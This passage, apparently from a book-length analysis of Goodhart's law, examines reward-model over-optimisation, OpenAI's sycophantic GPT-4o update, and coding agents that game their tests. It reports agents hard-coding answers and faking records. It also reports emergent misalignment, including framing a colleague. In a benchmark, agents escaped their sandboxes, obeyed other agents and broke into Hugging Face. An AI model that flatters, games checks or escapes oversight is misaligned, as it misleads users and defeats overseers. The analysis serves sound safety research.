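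Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the rise and fall of the true reward "an inevitable property" of best-of-n and similar methods, but their theorem shows only that the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It could also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

Even this seems too strong as they state it, because they put almost no conditions on how true reward depends on the score. Suppose the only good answers are those that score between the 60th and 70th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. A single answer is good about 10% of the time. The chance rises to 13% with best-of-2, falls to 2% with best-of-20, and rises to 63% with best-of-1,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if true reward itself changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may be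 true of many reward models, but a developer can't assume it.

### What later research adds to the curves

Some methods train the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs with these methods, even though there is no separate score to exploit. GPT-4 judged how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers, and the curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. A formula with d² in place of d × log d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than its exact formula.

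The original curves also left open how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

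√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two sets the limit. More data hardly helps if K is small, because the model can't move far enough to use it, and allowing the model to move further doesn't help if M is small.

Their theorem gives an exact upper limit under simplified assumptions:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. If σ = 1, p = 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9, and a KL divergence above 7.6 does not raise that limit. Best-of-n reaches this divergence at about 5,400 answers. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit only to 4.1. Ten times as many comparisons would justify sampling about ten times as many answers but would raise the limit by only 14%.

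A limit of this kind explains why performance stops improving, but not why it gets worse. Once optimisation has used all the information in the comparisons, more of it brings no gain, and whether it does harm depends on the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with newer and larger models than those used in 2022. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 choices made by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They then looked for the highest gold score each proxy could reach with best-of-n sampling of up to 8,192 answers. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. When they added noise that changed about a third of the gold model's choices, the figure fell to around 95%. The abstract's claim of 97% to 99% covers only the noise-free experiments.

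The results show clearly that additional data brings diminishing returns, since growth in proportion to M or to its square root fitted much worse than growth in proportion to the square root of log M. The evidence for the square root of log M specifically is weaker, because growth in proportion to log M fitted equally well for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't show what more comparisons per prompt would achieve. They also chose among existing answers or reweighted them, without retraining a language model. They list tests with real people and real training as future work.

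### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak. With the values in the table, stopping at 147 answers instead of 60,000 raises the gain from 0.66 to 1.00. Because the curve is flat at the top, a rough estimate of the peak would be enough.

But the proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so it doesn't show where the peak is. *Take Goodhart Seriously* stresses that nobody can locate the peak in advance. A developer can still find it during optimisation by having people, or a more expensive reward model, judge a sample of answers from time to time, which costs far less than having them judge every answer.

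Khalaf and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm that uses a set of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate the best setting, such as the best n. They also studied a softer version of best-of-n that picks answers at random but favours those with high scores. If three answers score 1, 2 and 3, one setting picks them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Ordinary best-of-n would always pick the third, even if its score were wrong.

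One experiment used a proxy that agreed with the true reward except on the top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse order. With the best setting, softer selection achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment trained small proxies on a gold model's choices, a quarter of which were deliberately reversed in some runs. The right setting reached the peak reward and avoided the decline after it. When selecting by a proxy's score lowered the true reward from the start, it was best to ignore the score.

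The method depends on the true scores, which came from a gold model in these experiments. It also relies on there being a single peak. If there are two peaks, as in the example with good answers at the 60th percentile and the very top, the algorithm might settle on the lower one.

### KL penalties

A KL penalty is also meant to keep optimisation from going too far, but Gao and colleagues found that it did no more than early stopping. The gold score levelled off sooner with the penalty, but at any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The proxy score at that distance was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold widened. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings. A penalty may still be convenient because it limits training automatically, but somebody has to choose its strength, and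 choosing well again requires some knowledge of the true reward.

KL divergence also protects poorly against rare but enormous errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi report that research in 2024 proved that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always some model with an extremely high proxy score, a small KL penalty and a low true reward.

Suppose a language model gives a certain meaningless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model wrongly scores it 1,000 points above average. If training makes the model give this answer to one user in 100, the average score rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.15, less than that from sampling two answers and keeping the higher-scoring one, so a KL penalty would have to be very strong to outweigh the 10 points.

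Even with smaller errors, the distance from the starting model is a poor guide to the harm. Wahi points out that a large change can be harmless if the reward model is accurate in that direction, while a small one can be enough to exploit a nearby error. He reports a case from a working system where a rewritten prompt, with no retraining, raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured. The system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

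### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Averaging works well if the models make different mistakes. If true values and errors have equal variance and the errors are independent, half of the gain in the score is real with one reward model, and 80% is real with the average of four.

But reward models trained on the same comparisons will probably share some mistakes, such as scoring long answers too highly. If half of the error variance is shared, averaging four models raises the real share only to 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. Optimisation can then still exploit the shared errors.

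Pessimistic scoring treats disagreement between reward models as a warning. Suppose three models give one answer 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 8 and 1. The second answer has the higher average, but a pessimistic developer would choose the first because the second's lowest score is only 1. This protects against errors that only some of the models make, but not against errors they all share. It also rejects unusual answers that are in fact better.

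Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles and pessimistic scores reduced over-optimisation. One is *Helping or herding? Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues say such methods have had mixed results and have the drawback of requiring extra computation or estimates of additional quantities.

### Better reward models and fresh comparisons

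The remedies above limit the damage from a faulty score, but developers can also try to repair the score itself. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak in the gold-model experiments, although Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests that additional data will bring smaller and smaller improvements.

Correcting a single known fault may not prevent over-optimisation. Models trained directly on people's choices tend to write longer and longer answers, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a correction for length. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Presumably training can still reinforce other features that people's choices happened to reward.

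A more general fix is to collect new comparisons during training. After some optimisation, people compare the model's latest answers, the developers train a new reward model on their choices, and optimisation continues. The new comparisons therefore cover the kinds of answers that optimisation has begun to produce. If long-winded answers have become common, for example, people can reject them.

Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the total distance d into k equal rounds would raise the gain from reinforcement learning by β × d × log k. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from a single round peaks at about 5, near d = 20. Dividing that distance into four rounds would raise the gain to about 12. They did not test this. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail if the rounds become too short.

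New comparisons also can't correct errors in people's own judgment. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every round will train the reward model to score the wrong answer higher. A gold-model experiment can't detect this because it defines the gold model's choices as correct, but developers who train on real users' approval have to deal with it.

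## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, partly by training it on users' approval. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users and endorsed their views so readily that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call this kind of flattery and agreement sycophancy.

OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). In both, the company describes its own mistake without providing the underlying data.

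### What OpenAI changed in training

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The balance between these signals shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers.

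Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users can rate an answer as soon as they read it, before they know whether the advice was good. Someone who asks whether to quit his job may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls his plan brave, and six months later regret quitting.

An invented example shows how a modest change in the balance between reward signals could have a large effect. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 5 points on the signal from users' clicks and 8 on the other signals, while a flattering answer scores 8 and 7. If clicks count for 20% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 points to 7.2, but at 30% the flattering answer wins by 7.3 to 7.1. Now suppose clicks originally counted for 10%, and two separate changes each added 10 percentage points.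 Either change alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but the two together would make training favour flattery.

### Why OpenAI released the update

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on standard sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and tracked their clicks, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used it. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

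Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back the update. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because it used much the same measure as the new training signal. If people click thumbs-up for flattery, training on clicks produces a more flattering model, and a trial that counts clicks then shows an improvement. The experts' impressions were more useful because they did not depend on user approval. Still, a vague feeling that something is off is a weak reason to cancel a release unless such feelings have usually been right, and OpenAI doesn't say how often they had been.

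OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. It was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

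### What OpenAI knows about the cause

On 29 April, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later, more cautious account, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each of the changes may have contributed. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" made the shift larger. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

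OpenAI therefore established that it had added the signal, that the new model was more sycophantic and that trial users approved of the model, but it only suspected that the signal was part of the cause. Neither account reports the direct test, which would be to train the same model again without the signal and compare the two.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said that this was the first time the company had used clicks as an additional reward, and that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. The timing would fit OpenAI's suspicion. However, in its April account OpenAI describes click feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, so the new part may have been how it used the clicks.

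### Whether people approve of answers that harm them

OpenAI's explanation is plausible only if people rate flattering answers more highly, even when the answers are bad. The main evidence that they do comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the forum had decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the person who wrote the top-voted reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention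 to clean up "commendable".

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with flattery than with criticism, on seven-point scales:

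| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

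The replies that made participants less willing to make amends received higher ratings for quality, so a developer who trained a model on these ratings would be rewarding harmful replies. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been flattered. Believing that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no significant difference to their judgement.

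The results for people's own conflicts are smaller and harder to interpret. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, so some participants who became more certain they were right may have been right. All three experiments measured intentions immediately after a single exchange, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised.

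A more serious limitation is that the experiments compared the flattering chatbot only with one that disapproved of the user. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that researchers had told this second chatbot to be critical but polite. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that flattery leaves people less willing to make amends than criticism does, but not that it is worse than a balanced answer or than not asking a chatbot at all.

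### Compared with a neutral chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking sides. In their study, 500 people talked briefly to unlabelled flattering, neutral and critical versions, then chose one to continue with. The flattering version received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

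So people prefer flattery even when the alternative isn't hostile, but the harm looks smaller in this comparison. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, talking once to the flattering chatbot about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than talking to the neutral one. Part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, but this is only a possibility because the two experiments used different questions.

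Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal problems with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The flattering chatbot's users did not spend less time with other people. This is a small difference on one of many measures, but it appeared after only 12 conversations, and some people talk to chatbots every day.

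### Compared with no chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,510 American participants to each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI advice, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

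The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings who talked to it made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On questions with a correct answer, their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had instead predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

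This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions some things the user hadn't thought of. In these decisions, the more flattering chatbot lost most of the benefit of ordinary AI advice, but its users still made choices no more extreme than those of people who had no advice.

Most of the decisions were impersonal, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more damage where a person's identity or pride is involved. But chatbots can also hinder people on impersonal tasks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot hindered them about as much as one told to confirm their guesses, and people who received unbiased feedback found the rule five times as often.

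### How much flattery people want

People may prefer flattery to neutrality without wanting ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale. Similarly, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that participants gave an "objective" chatbot lower ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust than an ordinary one, but their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from those of two more sycophantic versions.

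Users seem to penalise bluntness more than they reward extra praise. If so, training on approval would push a blunt model towards agreement but do little to push an already agreeable one further. This makes OpenAI's explanation somewhat less certain, because GPT-4o was probably agreeable before the update. The trial users liked the new version, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they liked the flattery or an improvement that came with it.

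The kind of flattery also matters. In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 participants, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) found that sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme than disagreeable ones did. One-sided facts caused this effect, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattering language did. A warm chatbot that gives both sides might therefore keep much of the approval and avoid much of the harm.

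Users are unlikely to correct the signal by marking down one-sided answers, because many don't notice the problem. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' study saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with chatbots, some participants noticed the sycophancy and asked "are you sure?" But one pointed out that only people who know the field can easily spot wrong answers.

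### New release rules and newer models

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good, and to giving more weight to experts' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These rules address the April mistake directly, since they let OpenAI reject an update that users like when other evidence shows problems.

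OpenAI's plans for training look less promising. OpenAI said in its first account that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But in Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, participants kept rating the flattering chatbot as more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. Measuring satisfaction over several weeks might therefore reward flattery too. OpenAI also promised to let users choose among several personalities, and the same research suggests that many would choose a flattering one.

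Conlon and Schwardmann measured sycophancy in 54 other models from eight companies by sending each the same 60 opening messages about users' decisions. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about one time in seven. Participants in the main experiment rated OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 0.18 points out of five higher for usefulness than GPT-4o, and it did not clearly distort their choices more. A company can evidently make its models more popular without making them more harmful in this respect. But the 60 messages were about matters such as savings and taxes, so a model could do well on them and still encourage an angry user to act on impulse.

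## AI agents that pursue the scorer instead of the task

In programming and mathematics, developers can use software to check a model's work instead of asking people for their opinions. A user may approve of an answer because it is flattering, but flattery can't make a faulty program run. Automated checks are cheap and objective, though a model can learn to pass them without doing the task.

### Why developers use automatic scoring

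An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by editing files and running commands. Suppose a programmer who earns £40 an hour needs half an hour to judge each program an agent writes. Judging 100,000 programs would cost £2 million, while a computer could test them all for very little. If both methods would produce an equally good agent, automatic tests are the efficient solution.

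A test usually rewards a correct final answer and ignores how the agent reached it. This leaves room for reward hacking, although Wang and colleagues note that people often assume such scoring is safe because it is objective. Tests also check only some of the many requirements a program has to meet, as Wahi points out.

Agents also have more ways to exploit a score than chatbots, which can only change their answers. An agent that can edit files may be able to rewrite the tests.

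### A program that only passes its tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent for a program that finds the nth prime number, and tests whether it returns 2 for the first prime, 11 for the fifth and 29 for the tenth. The agent could hard-code the answers by writing a program that looks up these three numbers and returns 0 for everything else. The program would pass every test, but anyone who asked for the sixth prime would get 0 instead of 13. A program that actually calculates primes but has a small mistake might fail one test and still be right for most numbers, so it would be more useful but score lower.

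Reinforcement learning can spread this trick quickly. Suppose an agent hard-codes the answers in 50 of 1,000 attempts. All 50 pass, but only 5% of the 950 honest attempts do. About 98 attempts earn a reward, and half of them are hard-coded, so training makes hard-coding much more common. If the problems were easier and 80% of the honest attempts passed, only 6% of the rewarded attempts would be hard-coded. The risk is greatest on tasks the agent can't do honestly, because every attempt that passes is then a hack.

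### What else changed in models that learned to hack

A user will probably soon notice a program that fails outside its tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported a more worrying effect. They studied reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, the kind used to train released models. They used coding tasks with known scoring flaws and told the models about the flaws, either in documents added to earlier training or in hints in the prompt.

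*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also faked agreement with their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, though the coding tasks had not taught them to do any of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces other, often worse kinds. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model Anthropic trained further on human feedback still misbehaved in some contexts.

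Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3, an openly available model. They gave it 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that a correct program would fail. In the runs where the model learned to hack, it hacked in nearly every attempt by the end. Its behaviour in unrelated scenarios worsened at about the same time. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

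Runs in which the model never learned to hack showed no such change. Training on flawed tests therefore left the model worse than it was before, and worse than training on sound tests would have left it.

These experiments show what can happen once a model hacks routinely, but not how often models start hacking without help. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose flawed tasks and described the flaws, and Jose and Stastny made honest success impossible. Jose and Stastny also used an AI judge to score the model's behaviour in invented scenarios, which may not match its behaviour in real use.

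### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

How far the misbehaviour spreads seems to depend on how the training prompt describes the hack. When MacDiarmid and colleagues added an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still hacked but did not become more broadly misaligned. One of Jose and Stastny's prompts included the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Their inoculated models misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to hack.

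A likely explanation is that models already associate cheating with other bad conduct. Rewarding a forbidden hack may strengthen that other conduct too, while rewarding a permitted hack does not.

Jose and Stastny also tried to change this association in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described hacking favourably, but once it had learned to hack, it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's descriptions of hacking are therefore a poor guide to how learning to hack will change it.

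Inoculation prompting may be less reliable than these results suggest. Jose and Stastny cite another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. They used small-scale training on example answers, not reinforcement learning. When the model had written the example answers itself, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the problem shrank but did not disappear.

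Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured this weakness for hard-coding. They trained models on hard-coded programs and then gave them new problems. The table shows how often one of the models, Qwen, hard-coded its answers:

| Training | Prompts that don't ask for hard-coding | Prompts that repeat or resemble the training instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.5% |
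| Hard-coded programs, no inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% |
| Inoculation in plain English | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Inoculation with an artificial word | 4.4% | 29.7% |

The plain-English instruction nearly eliminated hard-coding in ordinary use, but a user could bring it back by typing something similar. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the instruction with an artificial word that they removed from the model's vocabulary after training, so that users couldn't type it. They conclude that this hides the behaviour without deleting it. The method didn't work for sycophancy.

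Anthropic has nevertheless used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview. The technique is probably mainly useful against test flaws that developers haven't found. If they know about a flaw, repairing the test is better, because a model inoculated during reinforcement learning still hacks the test and writes programs that don't work.

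### Three scores for one model

Hacking also distorts tests of what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

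In June 2026, METR reported its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

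| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | – |

A simplified example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four properly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR excludes the tasks where it cheated. The time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

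METR normally counts cheating as failure, which underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out would make the model look too capable, because it probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard. Excluding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide range.

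METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. It also cautions that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded from other OpenAI test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

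The test was still better than no test, because the lowest figure gives a rough idea of what the model achieved without cheating. But automatic scoring saved less work than it was meant to, because METR had to judge which passes were genuine.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some agents instead escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

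According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

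According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products. It withdrew the research model from use, paused some training and delayed its largest planned training run.

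The incident was unusually large, but other agents have cheated on tests. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

### What the agents were looking for

METR's investigation suggests that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Early coverage, including The Decoder's, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions to the benchmark.

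METR had AI systems classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30.

These figures are uncertain because METR had no time to check the classifications carefully and found the two motives hard to separate. The investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, spent only six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 very long records, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

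But the agents' other activity also suggests that they were pursuing the scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. The published description of ExploitGym led them to expect a second check, on whether they had used the specified weakness, and they spent days trying to satisfy or fool it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have received full marks by submitting their flags. According to OpenAI, none of this activity improved their scores.

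### How far the score explains the attack

Proxy optimisation explains the agents' cheating better than it explains why so many of them joined an attack on another company. The flag was a proxy for skill at exploiting software, and the agents found a way to produce it without showing that skill. An agent that responded only to its actual score could have stopped there, but these agents responded to what they had read about the scorer, so they kept going after further effort had become useless.

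Earlier training may have encouraged this. OpenAI examined a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and for the code that evaluated them. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package copied the original and earned a high reward. OpenAI says only that such rewards may have contributed to the later behaviour. Training a similar model without those rewards would test this directly. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

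Impossible tasks also played a large part. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that agents can't break into roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified weakness. Agents can pass these tasks only by cheating, as with Jose and Stastny's deliberately wrong tests.

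OpenAI identifies unauthorised communication as a separate cause, and believes it grew out of training in which agents learned to work together. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent reasoned that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after another agent told it to go ahead. A few agents refused to take part.

An agent's own score can't explain all of this cooperation. Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up their remaining chance of success to gather information for others. METR found little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. A better scorer might have removed the original reason to cheat, but it would not have taught agents to ignore instructions from strangers.

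Finally, OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses for released products. In a later test, ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. With these protections, the same incentive to cheat would probably have led to much less harm.

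### What a better test would have cost

For Hugging Face, this evaluation was clearly worse than no evaluation. But OpenAI had a good reason to run it, because developers need to know what a model can do before they can choose safeguards for it. It is fairer to compare this evaluation with the same one run with working safeguards and no impossible tasks. That version would have cost more to prepare, but probably far less than the break-in. Automatic scoring looked cheap partly because the calculation left out the risk to other companies.

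Removing every impossible task may not be practical, because it can be hard to prove that a weakness can't be exploited. OpenAI is therefore developing scoring that rewards agents for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should reduce the pressure to cheat, but it could also reward agents for giving up on tasks that are merely hard, so developers would need to include tasks they know are possible and check how often agents wrongly give up.

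OpenAI also plans to score how an agent completes a task, not only whether it does. Such a check would catch a hard-coded program that passes every test. But the agents in July expected one, so some looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. This kind of scoring therefore requires records that agents can't alter.

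## How the cases compare, and which remedies fit which cause

In each of the seven cases, someone chose an efficient way to get a result. The cases differ in who responded, how bad the outcome was, and what would have been better.

| Case | Efficient solution | Proxy | Who or what responded | Result | Worse than what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil forfeiture | Take offenders' property and let police keep it | Value of property seized | Police departments | Unclear: more arrests that raise money, mixed effects on crime | Abolition, if losses to unconvicted owners count heavily |
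| HFC-23 credits | Buy emission cuts where they are cheapest | Tonnes of waste gas destroyed | Chemical factories | Reversal for waste made only to be destroyed; total emissions under the CDM roughly unchanged | Paying only what destruction costs |
| Day-care fines | Charge parents for lateness | None | Parents | Reversal | No fine |
| Four-hour target | Set one deadline for all emergency patients | Share of patients who leave within four hours | Hospital staff | Probably a net gain | Probably not worse than no deadline |
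| Reward models | Let software judge answers | Reward model's score | The language model, or the choice among its answers | Gain, then reversal | Stopping at the peak |
| GPT-4o update | Train partly on users' clicks | Thumbs-up ratings | The language model | Reversal | The previous version |
| AI agents | Let software test the work | Passed tests | The agents | Reversal | The same tests with safeguards and no impossible tasks |

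The day-care case involved no proxy because the researchers counted late arrivals, which the fine was meant to reduce. The fine failed on that measure, so Goodhart's law doesn't describe it. In most of the other cases the measure improved, and the question is why the outcome didn't always improve too.

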